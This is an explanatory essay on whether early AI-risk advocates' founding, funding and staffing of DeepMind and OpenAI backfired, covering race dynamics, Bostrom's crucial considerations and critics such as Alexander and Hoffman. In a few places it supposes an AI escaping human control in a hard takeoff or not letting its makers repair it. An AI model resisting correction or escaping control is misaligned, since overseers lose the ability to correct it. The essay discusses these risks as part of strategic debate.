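# Backfire from acting on immature AI risk strategy

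## The argument from past backfires to more research

Since the early 2000s, a small but growing circle of researchers, writers and donors has warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could become far more capable than people, escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Members of this circle then helped to found, fund and staff the companies that now compete to build such systems. Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at two of those companies, DeepMind and OpenAI, recounts the field's history in *What just happened?* (2026). He writes that the two leading developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can generalise about as widely as people can) both started in the name of alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Both relied in large part on the ideas, talent and money of people who cared about alignment.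 Those people had planned to make alignment advance faster than AI's abilities, but Ngo thinks they have mostly had the opposite effect.

Outside critics make a similar argument with less sympathy. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that the belief that superintelligent AI was achievable and supremely powerful inspired OpenAI and other labs, and that the people who spread it are now taking much the same message to Western governments.

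Some people conclude from this history that the field acted before it understood its situation and should now put more resources into understanding it. This argument depends on several claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

### Terms and steps

An AI risk strategy is a view of which actions would lower the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, and in what order to take them. Examples include starting a careful company to build advanced AI before a careless one does, and persuading governments to license the largest AI projects. Strategy research is high-level research on how best to reach a high-level goal, here reducing risk from AI. Capabilities are what AI systems can do, as distinct from how safe or well-aimed they are. Developers are in a race when each gives up some caution to avoid falling behind the others.

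An action backfires when people mean it to lower AI risk but it raises the risk compared with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a safety-minded team builds a powerful model in March. If a rival would have built the same model in April with less testing, the team may have lowered the risk even though it added to capabilities. If no rival was within three years of building it, the same act looks much worse.

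Ngo calls the tendency of people or movements to produce the opposite of their stated goals "pessimization". In *Pragmatism and Pessimization*, the second part of the history, Ngo blames alignment researchers for pessimization at all three leading companies. But Ngo does not claim to know that faster AI progress was bad for the world, so a reader could accept every fact in the account and still doubt that anything backfired.

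With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows:

1. Early actions by people who feared advanced AI raised the risk from it.
2. The actions raised the risk because the actors misjudged their situation.
3. Study beforehand could have corrected the misjudgement.
4. The field is still about as ignorant as it was then.
5. So people who want to lower the risk should put more of their effort into study before they take further action.

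The argument concludes that there should be more research than there is now, which is compatible with plenty of action. It depends on all four premises being true. Someone who gave each premise a 70 percent chance and treated them as independent would give all four together only about 24 percent. That does not make the conclusion improbable, because people can reach it through a different argument, as its best-known defenders did.

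### The case for strategy research

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson (2019) gave the conclusion its fullest defence in *A Case for Strategy Research*. They argued from how little anyone knew about reducing existential risk in general (threats of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects), not from the history of the labs, and they wrote before Anthropic or ChatGPT existed. The article also served as a rationale for Convergence, a new strategy research organisation, so they were recommending work they meant to do themselves.

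They sort research by how directly it bears on action. Values research is about what is worth wanting, and it produces a high-level goal, such as minimising existential risk. Strategy research is about how best to reach that goal. Tactics research is about how to carry out one part of the resulting plan. For example, if the plan includes easing the competition around human-level AI, a tactical question would be how to foster trust between the American and Chinese governments. People who skip strategy research still act on a strategy, but it is an implicit, unexamined one. Their example is the rule that when something seems important, one should try to persuade influential people of it. They call this rule naive and warn that following it can do harm.

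They judged how much a field knows by comparing it with full clarity, and thought people working on existential risk had only a basic understanding of each part. With full clarity, strategists would know who the relevant actors are, what actions are available, how the future might develop from each action, which sequences of actions make good plans, and how to rank those plans. They would also know that they had missed nothing important.

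The resources each level should get then depend on the maturity of the field. In their model, the total value produced by research at one level follows a stretched S-curve as the field progresses. Value grows slowly at first because strategists who are unsure of their values work on questions that turn out not to matter, and because a young field has no agreed concepts or central questions, so somebody must first disentangle them. Growth speeds up once researchers can tell in advance which questions are irrelevant and each good answer suggests several new questions. It slows again once they have either answered the big questions or found them intractable, and by then research at the level below is ready to grow quickly in value.

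The value of adding another researcher or dollar depends on the current slope of each curve. The authors' rule of thumb is to work at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information, which in 2019 they thought was strategy. They still wanted some tactical work and some action, partly to learn from it and partly so that people would be ready when strategy research produced insights.

The model is a sketch with no data behind the curves. An S-curve is flat at the beginning, so a field that knows almost nothing about strategy may get little from its next strategy paper. The immaturity that the authors give as a reason for more research is therefore also, on their own account, a reason to expect slow progress. Their conclusion also requires either that the field has already reached the steep part of the curve, or that the slow early work is worth doing because the field cannot reach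 the steep part without it.

Rozendal and colleagues grant that action teaches things that outside observation cannot. For example, it is hard to know how receptive policy makers are to talk of existential risk without talking to some of them. But approaching the wrong ones, or the right ones in the wrong way, may make governments less likely to take the subject seriously. Uninformed action, they write, "may backfire catastrophically in hard-to-reverse and hard-to-predict ways". Such mistakes are harder to undo than those of ordinary trial and error, which makes them a more dangerous way to learn. Strategy research seems to them less likely to do direct harm, since its advice is general and leaves time to catch an error before anyone acts on it. Their argument is theoretical and its examples of harm are hypothetical, so the history of the AI companies matters because it might supply real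 ones.

The authors conceded that strategic insight takes time to develop into action, so the sooner human-level AI arrives, the stronger the case for acting on present best guesses. They were unsure when it would arrive and reluctant to act as if time were short, because actions taken on that assumption, such as raising the alarm without nuance, often seemed to them harmful in the long run. The concession matters more today than it did in 2019. Ngo, who is wary of haste, writes that developers are now much closer to AGI.

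Research is also useful only if it affects what people do. If enough sound strategy already exists but too few people are willing and able to follow it, research funding would do more good if spent on lobbying or on giving influence to people who make good decisions. Others may also act first, for instance by adopting premature national AI policies that are hard to undo. It can then be right to intervene to limit the damage, even if everyone would have been better off had nobody acted early.

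Strategy research can itself do harm. It may uncover new routes to catastrophe and so inspire malicious or careless people, a danger called an information hazard. Bad research may confuse the people it should guide, and any research may waste talent and money. Researchers who overstate how uncertain everything is could also hold back careful actors while less careful ones take the lead. Safety-minded people used very similar reasoning to justify starting AI companies.

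Some readers of the article took these points further. One argued that public strategy research probably does more harm than good, because good work runs into information hazards and bad work creates confusion. A reply gave counterexamples, including public work on the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that when any member of a group can act alone, the one who most overrates an action is the most likely to take it. Another reader asked why anyone should expect useful strategy in domains where so little can be predicted. The reply, that better prediction requires strategy research, assumes what the reader doubted.

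### Bostrom on signs and crucial considerations

The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. *Superintelligence 29*, an online reading group's notes on the book's last chapter, on what to do when so much is unclear, gives Bostrom's two tests for a good project: it should have positive value across many scenarios and moral views, and it should achieve a lot for the effort. Bostrom thinks strategic analysis passes both tests, and so does capacity building, such as gathering supporters and donors who can respond to new information. One member of the group objected that preferring robust projects to those with the best expected result sounds like a mere dislike of ambiguity, but allowed that the preference could make sense if people tend to overestimate the benefits of what they do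 and underestimate the harms.

Rozendal and colleagues quote Bostrom's reason for ranking analysis so high: "For many key parameters, we are radically uncertain even about their sign". A parameter is a feature of the world that people might increase or decrease, such as the speed of progress in computer hardware. Its sign is positive if more of it makes things better and negative if more makes things worse. Misjudging the size of an effect wastes some effort, but people who misjudge the sign do more damage the harder they work, which is a backfire if the parameter affects AI risk.

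In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk given in Oxford, Bostrom (2014) went through a list of such parameters. Slower hardware progress looked better to him than faster, because fast computers would bring AI sooner and let people build it with less understanding. He also thought it looked better for the leading AI project to be years ahead of its nearest rival, so that it could slow down near the end and add safety measures. He found it very hard to tell whether economic growth was good or bad on balance. Even a secretary who set up a mailing list for Oxford's computer scientists might make the world worse in expectation by speeding up AI a little.

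A crucial consideration is an idea or argument that would overturn one's conclusions about where to direct effort, rather than call for a small correction. *Crucial consideration*, an entry in an online wiki, traces the concept to a 2007 article by Bostrom. In a talk, Bostrom described a hiker who carefully adjusts course and calculates how much water to carry, then notices that the compass's magnet has come loose, which makes all the earlier fine-tuning worthless.

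The talk's main example from technology policy is nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules. It promises better medicine and clean energy, so donors should fund it. But it could also produce new weapons of mass destruction, so perhaps they should not. Yet somebody will almost certainly develop it eventually, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will do it, so responsible people should fund it after all. If the responsible people are already ahead, though, extra money would only bring the danger closer and leave less time to prepare. But serious preparation may begin only when a large project is under way, and a project that starts early takes longer, which is a reason to start at once. Bostrom went through several more reversals and saw no clear reason to think the last one was final.

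Bostrom remarked that the same template could apply to other technologies, and a year later the idea that somebody would build AI anyway, so it had better be us, helped launch OpenAI. On this picture, founders who misjudged their situation followed the reasoning for three turns and stopped where a fourth might have changed their minds. But the picture supports step 3 less than it first appears to. If every further turn can reverse the conclusion, more analysis may keep changing the plan without showing which reversal to trust.

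Bostrom advised against hasty action, especially where it can't be undone, and recommended investing in the search for missing considerations. He also advised changing one's estimates by less than a new argument first seems to warrant, because another may soon follow. Even so, in the talk he rated the growth of effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, as "robustly good". Ngo now counts that movement's style of reasoning among the things that led alignment researchers astray. If Ngo is right, Bostrom, one of the field's most careful strategists, was too sure that the movement's growth was good.

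### What would have to be true

Step 1 depends on whether the race would have come as fast without these actions, and the answer may differ by kind of action. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, first planned to build a safe superhuman AI itself. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) doubts that this plan sped up the race much, but sees a strong prima facie case that MIRI's loud warnings about superintelligence did. Those warnings also helped build the field of alignment. Step 1 also depends on whether the known cases are a fair sample. People may retell stories of actions that backfired more readily than stories of actions that worked, in which case a few memorable failures would be weak evidence about early actions in general.

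Steps 2 and 3 depend on whether the actors lacked knowledge or had bad incentives. More research would not have stopped founders who understood the danger and went ahead for money, status or power. Wei Dai argues that good enough arguments against MIRI's plan were available early on, even without the later evidence that alignment is technically hard, which suggests that thought alone could have found the error. But Dai was making such arguments from 2004, and MIRI held to versions of the plan for years afterwards, so finding the error was not enough to get people to act on it. In a comment on Ngo's history, Dai attributes the failure to humans in general, and MIRI in particular, being really bad at strategy. If so, more strategy research might produce mostly more bad strategy, and the record of the groups that put research first is a direct test of step 3.

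Step 4 depends on how much the field has learned. A later Convergence Analysis list of crucial questions about the long-term future still included whether work to reduce AI risk would speed up AI development, and whether that would raise existential risk overall. Ngo thinks the alignment community is learning very badly from the past decade. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* reports some current strategies that Ngo expects to repeat old mistakes, including trusting Anthropic as people once trusted OpenAI and doing alignment research that closely resembles capabilities work. However, repeated mistakes are weak evidence of ignorance, since people who know better also repeat mistakes.

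Step 5 raises the question of how much the record should increase the value of further research. The answer depends on the value of information, meaning how much better a decision is likely to turn out if people learn something first, and on what happens while they study.

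## DeepMind and the early AI-risk community, 2010 to 2014

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, the earliest company in this history, in London in 2010 to build AGI. Legg had links to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, as MIRI was then called. The institute's founder, the self-taught AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced Hassabis to DeepMind's first major investor. Two later investors put money in because they feared what companies like DeepMind might build.

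### Legg's warning and Legg's plan

Legg wrote a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and won a $10,000 Singularity Institute prize. At Halloween 2009 Legg gave a talk in London. Wood (2009), who was in the audience, summarises it in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. On the last slide, Legg assumed that by the early 2020s powerful desktop computers would be common, and researchers would have strong learning algorithms and a fairly good understanding of how brains learn from reward. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI. Some would get promising results and gain access to far larger supercomputers, where superintelligence might appear suddenly and behave unpredictably. Legg expected there would still be no practical theory of "Friendly AI", the institute's term for AI that stays safe for people however intelligent it becomes.

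Legg nevertheless wanted to go ahead with building AGI. A blog post from the same year, quoted in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, explains why. Legg understood the institute to believe that AGI was so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated effort, aiming at a provably correct design, could be safe. Legg thought that betting on a single, highly constrained project was almost certain to fail, and instead proposed "a kind of AGI VC company", a parent organisation that would fund several promising teams and drop those that stalled. It would develop general safety ideas in the background until one team made serious progress, and then concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

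The reasoning is respectable because it is hard to make a machine safe before anyone knows how it will work, as Legg said again in 2011. But the plan needs someone who notices serious progress in time and has the authority to shift the leading team's priority from speed to safety. In a company, that authority ultimately belongs to the owners.

### The Singularity Summit and the first money

Two accounts cover what happened next. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the AI labs, draws on interviews with more than 80 people. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is a biography of Hassabis. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), where Mallaby works, says the book is based partly on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis. Mallaby is therefore well informed about Hassabis's motives and likely to be sympathetic to them.

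In 2010 Legg took Hassabis to look for seed money at the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. According to a newsletter's *Book Review* of Mallaby, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel, a technology investor. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article by Hodson, describes Hassabis on a stage by San Francisco Bay that August, hesitating before saying "AGI" aloud. Few investors took AGI seriously at the time.

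Metz and colleagues also credit Yudkowsky with the introduction. Hassabis prepared for a year to meet Thiel and planned to open with chess, which both men loved. They met at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house. Thiel and his venture capital firm then agreed to invest £1.4 million, about $2.25 million. Hodson says DeepMind raised £2 million in total.

Thiel does not seem to have invested for safety reasons. Hodson reports that Thiel feared the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence takes off, would come too slowly. A *Book review* of Mallaby on LessWrong, an online forum used by many people who worry about AI, adds that Thiel liked the investment partly because it was contrarian. So a network that existed largely to warn about AGI led DeepMind to an investor who wanted AGI sooner.

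According to Metz and colleagues, DeepMind's founders believed that understanding AI's risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Suleyman saw no contradiction in this, since the goal was to reduce the technology's downsides, not to pause its development. Hassabis, by Mallaby's account, hoped to gather the best scientists in one secluded project, somewhat like the Manhattan Project, and have them build safe superintelligence together. The plan could work only if DeepMind stayed so far ahead, or so attractive to talent, that nobody serious would start a second project.

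### Tallinn and Musk

Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had made a fortune from Skype, doubted that AI was dangerous until a four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in March 2009. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) describes him as an early backer and board member of DeepMind. In a correction to the claim that *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that his fund had skipped the first funding round, invested in the second and third, and ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

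Tallinn told Semafor that the aim of such investments was "to displace money that doesn't care". This works when a company has more willing investors than it needs, because a concerned investor can then take the place of an indifferent one. If the company is short of money, the investment pays for more research instead. DeepMind did run short, and by late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing because it had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. Tallinn's money probably displaced some other investment and also paid for some additional research. It also came with a board seat, which gave him more influence than a 1 percent stake would.

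Tallinn explained the thinking behind this in an exchange with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster in double digits and compared the situation to having a terminal disease, where doing nothing is much worse than trying something too early. He knew of two to five research groups that took safety seriously, and he wanted many more, "be they commercial or not".

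Elon Musk met Hassabis around 2012 at a conference that Thiel's fund organised. Over lunch at SpaceX, Musk explained his plan to settle Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not thought of this, and soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. *Elon Musk Invested in DeepMind to Keep an Eye on AI's Progress* (AI Business, 2017) reports that Musk later gave Vanity Fair the same reason. Metz and colleagues do not say how much he invested.

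A small shareholder can monitor a company but has little influence over it. Musk may have helped bring about an outcome he feared. The LessWrong *Book review* reports that he bragged about the investment to Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, and that this possibly helped prompt Google to buy DeepMind. Page also saw a demonstration of DeepMind's system playing Atari games, which might have been enough by itself to persuade him. Musk later fell out with Page over whether it mattered if machines replaced humanity.

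### The sale to Google

Hassabis had always told DeepMind's staff that the company would remain independent, which he believed was the best way to stop its technology from becoming dangerous. In late 2012, the Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton and two students auctioned their services after their neural network had recognised common objects with surprising accuracy. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out, and Google won at $44 million. According to Metz and colleagues, the price of AI talent convinced Hassabis that DeepMind had no choice but to sell.

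The founders set two conditions for selling DeepMind: nobody could use its technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money than Google did but would not accept the conditions. Google bought the company in 2014 for $650 million according to Metz and colleagues, or $600 million according to Hodson.

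Hassabis also considered factors other than safety when choosing a buyer. The LessWrong *Book review* says that he turned Facebook down because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind early in 2014, but Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. At the time, no independent company had shown that it could raise the money needed. The reviewer points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later did so, though with difficulty.

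### The ethics board and the attempts to leave

9to5Google, drawing on Hodson's article, reports that Google and DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and it gave an Ethics Board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might build. Legg's 2009 plan had reserved its main safety effort for roughly that stage. But control of a future AGI gave the board little influence over the years of commercial work that would come first.

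The board first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, both attended. By the end of the year Musk had helped to start OpenAI, and Hoffman later sat on OpenAI's board. Mallaby writes that the two listened to DeepMind's plans and then "used what they had heard to double-cross" Hassabis. That is probably Hassabis's view, and Musk already had other reasons to want a rival. Even so, at a meeting called to keep one AGI project safe, DeepMind had briefed people who were about to back a second one. OpenAI's founding ended Hassabis's hope of a single project.

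Hassabis and Suleyman then tried to make DeepMind independent of Google again. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Mallaby's book, reports that they persuaded Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards the effort, and that lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. The options included a partial spinout and a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use, according to Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Singh and the podcast *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* (2021) both report that Google ended the talks in April 2021. From then on, DeepMind's work was to be reviewed by an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives, although the founders had asked for an independent board.

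Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, in April 2023, as it hurried to answer OpenAI's ChatGPT. "This is wartime," Hassabis told Mallaby around that time. Hassabis gave up the chief executive's job to become chairman in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), staff said that control was drifting to Google's headquarters in California. Google disputed this and said the unit would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

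The ban on military use also seems to have failed. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a 2026 forum post, relays the account of Alex Turner, who resigned from Google after he tried and failed to stop the company from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons.

There is still a case for the sale. Google's money let DeepMind's scientists do long-term research without worrying much about revenue, and Hassabis told Axios that the company felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about earning money, for example through advertising. An independent DeepMind would have had to keep finding investors, who might have pushed it harder to earn revenue.

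### Altman's post about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". As quoted in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman said that Yudkowsky got "many of us" interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when few respectable people would discuss the subject, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

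Some of the post's claims are much better supported than others, though people often cite it as proof that the warnings backfired. Altman did not found or fund DeepMind and was writing more than twelve years after the event, so his claim about DeepMind is hearsay, although other accounts of the introduction to Thiel support it. He is a much better witness on OpenAI, which he co-founded, and on what drew people like himself to AGI. The comparison with everyone else in the field is an opinion, and Altman labelled it as one.

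When the post appeared, ChatGPT was about two months old, and Yudkowsky had recently blamed Altman and others like him for putting humanity in danger. The press article reposted as *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) notes that one could read the post as trolling. Telling a critic that he did more than anyone to create the thing he fears is an effective taunt whether or not it is true. The post also doesn't establish whether DeepMind would have found funding elsewhere, which would require evidence about other investors.

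### What an observer could have known in 2010

A careful observer in 2010 could already have seen that safety research was likely to lag behind, because Legg had said so publicly a year before co-founding the company. It was also clear that people who heard the institute's warnings did not necessarily stop building AI. Ben Goertzel was advising the institute while working on his own AI project. After people influenced by the institute criticised that project, he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* in October 2010.

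Losing control of DeepMind was also foreseeable. Venture investors generally expect to sell their shares at a profit, and a large technology company is an obvious buyer. In 2010, anyone considering who would own DeepMind's work in five years should have thought it would probably be someone outside the community worried about AI risk. Predicting this required no theory of AI, and it mattered directly to Legg's plan to add safety once a design was working.

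People were discussing the danger of a race within a year of the first investment. Legg said in 2011 that greater awareness of AI risk could help or harm, because large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. That May, Tallinn wrote to Karnofsky that groups with competing AGIs would be under "enormous strategic pressure" to make theirs the most powerful. Karnofsky agreed but did not think this was very relevant, because he expected that whoever switched on such a system first would probably win. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined one of their calls and questioned the analogy of defusing a bomb. He said the actions they associated with defusing it were perhaps "the ones most likely to set off the bomb".

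Nobody in 2010 could have known that neural networks would improve so sharply in 2012, what Google would pay for DeepMind, or that Musk would help start a competitor. It was much easier to see that DeepMind's founders might lose control of the company than to judge whether backing it would make the world more dangerous overall. Legg's forecast that many groups would attempt AGI also gave the company the familiar defence that, since somebody would build it anyway, careful people should.

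## OpenAI as a safety-minded answer to Google, 2015 to 2019

After buying DeepMind, Google owned the strongest AGI project in the world. A few rich and well-connected people who feared AGI decided that someone else should build it first, and they founded OpenAI. Much of their reasoning is now public in their own words because Musk later sued the company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on LessWrong, combines emails from the court file with others that OpenAI published in its own defence. Both sides had reasons to pick messages that suited them. One reader of the archive also suspects that people at this level discuss power mainly by phone, so the emails may leave out the franker conversations.

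### From *Superintelligence* to a rival lab

Musk and Altman, who would co-chair OpenAI, had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and met him at least once in 2015, according to a commenter on the email archive. At the time, Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups. Founding a lab was fairly different from the strategic analysis and capacity building that Bostrom recommended in the book.

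In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, brought together AI researchers and people worried about AI at a conference in Puerto Rico. Musk gave the institute $10 million to pass on to researchers. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the yearly budgets of MIRI and of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, at about $1 million each, so Musk's gift would have paid for both groups for about five years.

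On 25 May, four months after the conference, Altman emailed Musk that he thought humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, with a non-profit holding the technology for the world and start-up-like pay for the researchers. In June he proposed that a team of seven to ten people try to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement", and that five people, including Musk, Altman and Bill Gates, decide how to use it.

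Altman also had a letter calling for AI regulation. He suggested holding it back until the lab was under way, when he could present it as the work of someone who was building AI himself. Musk replied "Agree on all" the same evening. In the surviving emails, the two men did not otherwise discuss starting a new competitor before calling for regulation.

Hassabis complained that Musk double-crossed him. Musk endorsed the plan for a rival in his reply of 24 June, seven weeks before DeepMind's ethics board met, so he did not get the idea from the meeting. But he already had that plan when he listened to DeepMind's plans there.

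Musk testified in 2026 that Larry Page had predicted an AI utopia and called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital life, and that OpenAI exists because of the "speciesist" remark (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). In Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk says he looked for the opposite of Google and arrived at an open-source non-profit.

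The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015. Musk had told them to name a much bigger sum than $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and had promised to cover whatever others did not give. They announced $1 billion but expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years (The Kurzweil Library, *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*, 2015). OpenAI later said the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors (Fortune, 2024).

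Competition with DeepMind began on the day of the launch. Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join OpenAI, and the founders raised each person's salary by $100,000. A bidding war for staff does not by itself make anyone less careful, but ten weeks later Musk told his colleagues to fill the company with "a high sense of urgency" and wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress.

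### Many AIs instead of one

The public case for OpenAI was an argument about power. The founders wrote in their launch post, which Conn (2015) reposted that day in *OpenAI Announced*, that AI should extend individual human wills and be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The Next Web reported that OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

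Musk and Altman gave the reasoning in a launch interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Musk said that having many AIs was probably better than having a small number. Levy asked whether a "Dr. Evil" could use what they gave away. Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise restrain the occasional bad actor. He said nothing could restrain a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else.

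The full argument was roughly that someone would build AGI regardless, probably Google if no one else stepped in, and that whoever had the only AGI would have power over everybody else. No one could dominate if many people had AIs of about the same strength. Open research would keep the AIs about equally strong, so a non-profit with no shareholders should get to the frontier and share what it found. *Elon Musk's Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse* (2017), a Vanity Fair article, attributes the same view to Musk, saying he thought it better to reach super-AI first and distribute it than to let governments or technology companies conceal it, even companies that his friends run.

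The argument holds only if people can control the AIs they receive and defenders can keep up with attackers who have the same AIs. The second condition is more plausible for spam or hacking than for engineered diseases.

### Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers among people worried about AI, objected six days after OpenAI's launch. In *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander (2015) imagines a group in 1920 who fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb because uranium is scarce. They invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from Model T car parts, though a small mistake in assembly blows up half the planet. They send the instructions to every household, which prevents the monopoly but leads to everyone's death within a week.

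The argument behind the story concerns two imaginary AI developers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and will test for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins if they start level. People worried about AI had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give that side a big enough lead to allow time for testing. If Dr. Good publishes the work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the least careful developer in the world determines how soon the AI is used.

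How bad this is depends on two questions that the founders had not addressed in public. The first is how fast AI would improve. In a "hard takeoff", AI might go from a cow's intelligence to far beyond a human's in about a month. Alexander thought this plausible because evolution took some twenty million years to get from horned cattle to hominids with spears, but those hominids took only tens of thousands more to build nuclear weapons. The birth canal also limits the size of human brains, but not of computers. A hard takeoff would leave no period in which many people owned comparable AIs that could hold each other in check.

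The other question is whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Levy and the founders talked about who would "use" one, which assumed that people could control it. Alexander replied that everyone should celebrate if even Dr. Evil managed to use one, because a controllable superintelligence was more than anyone had a right to expect. Google can repair Google Maps when it sends a driver towards a cliff, but an AI more capable than its makers might not let them repair it.

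Alexander granted that OpenAI's model made sense if progress was slow and control was easy. But he argued that openness risked extinction to avoid concentrated power, and that the founders had not shown concentrated power was bad enough to justify that risk. Competitors and governments can limit a company's power, since Microsoft had dominated desktop software and then lost ground to competitors, and governments break up monopolies. A company could overpower the state, the founders' most extreme fear, only if AI improved too quickly for the state to react, which is also when sharing the designs would be most dangerous.

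AI has since advanced over years rather than within a month, which counts against the hard-takeoff part of the case, at least at the levels AI has reached so far. Alexander's point that a careless developer gains by skipping tests doesn't depend on a sudden jump. But he was arguing against publishing, and the point applies to founding a second lab only if that lab publishes or hurries the first. Alexander had also heard from people in the field that several teams were already racing faster than anyone expected, and he wondered whether OpenAI was an act of desperation by people who saw no better option.

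The founders learned of the objection almost immediately. The Future of Life Institute, which had just received Musk's $10 million, republished it. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers sent Musk a link to it and warned that open-sourcing AI might make the world more dangerous. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher hired from Google. Sutskever answered within the hour. He accepted that openness would help an unscrupulous developer in a hard takeoff, and said OpenAI should become less open as AI got closer. He said "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

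Within a month of the launch, the founders had privately agreed to drop the policy Altman had described to Levy, of sharing anything the group developed with everyone. They were vaguer in public, though Brockman did tell a Wired fact-checker that March that giving away research was best in the short term but might not be later. Withholding research addressed the worry about careless users, but it also removed the mechanism that was supposed to keep many AIs equally strong, since labs that stop publishing as they approach AGI leave it to whoever is already ahead. Nobody in the exchange asked how a second leading lab would affect DeepMind's willingness to be careful.

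### Hoffman's objection and the replies

In 2017, Ben Hoffman, a writer in the same community, asked that question in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He splits the problem into two cases.

Suppose first that OpenAI and DeepMind are doing work that leads towards superintelligence. DeepMind used to be far enough ahead to stop and check its work when something looked dangerous. With a credible competitor close behind, it has less room to do so. OpenAI therefore made DeepMind more dangerous, however dangerous one thought it was alone. Each team trusts itself more than the other, so each may skip some safety work to keep the other from finishing first, and each will hurry more when it sees the other hurrying. Published results would help other competitors, who might care less about safety than either team.

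In the second case, the two labs' methods stop making progress long before superintelligence. OpenAI then does little direct harm, but it draws money, talent and attention away from groups working on the long-run problem. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, had just made its biggest grant ever, to OpenAI. Hoffman thought this case was more likely than the first. He also wrote that many people in the AI risk community had tried to construct a defence of OpenAI, but that he had found nobody who would say they personally thought OpenAI as conceived was a good idea.

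Several replies discussed how machine learning researchers saw people who worried about superintelligence. One commenter wrote that most researchers considered them uneducated cranks. Another, who had worked at a machine learning start-up, disagreed and said that colleagues there had debated the danger over lunch and took it seriously. But their models still struggled with basic language tasks and had nothing resembling a will of their own, and the commenter expected developers to become much more careful as superintelligence got closer. A third was more afraid that states or criminals would build a dangerous AI on purpose and that researchers would have to rush to build defences.

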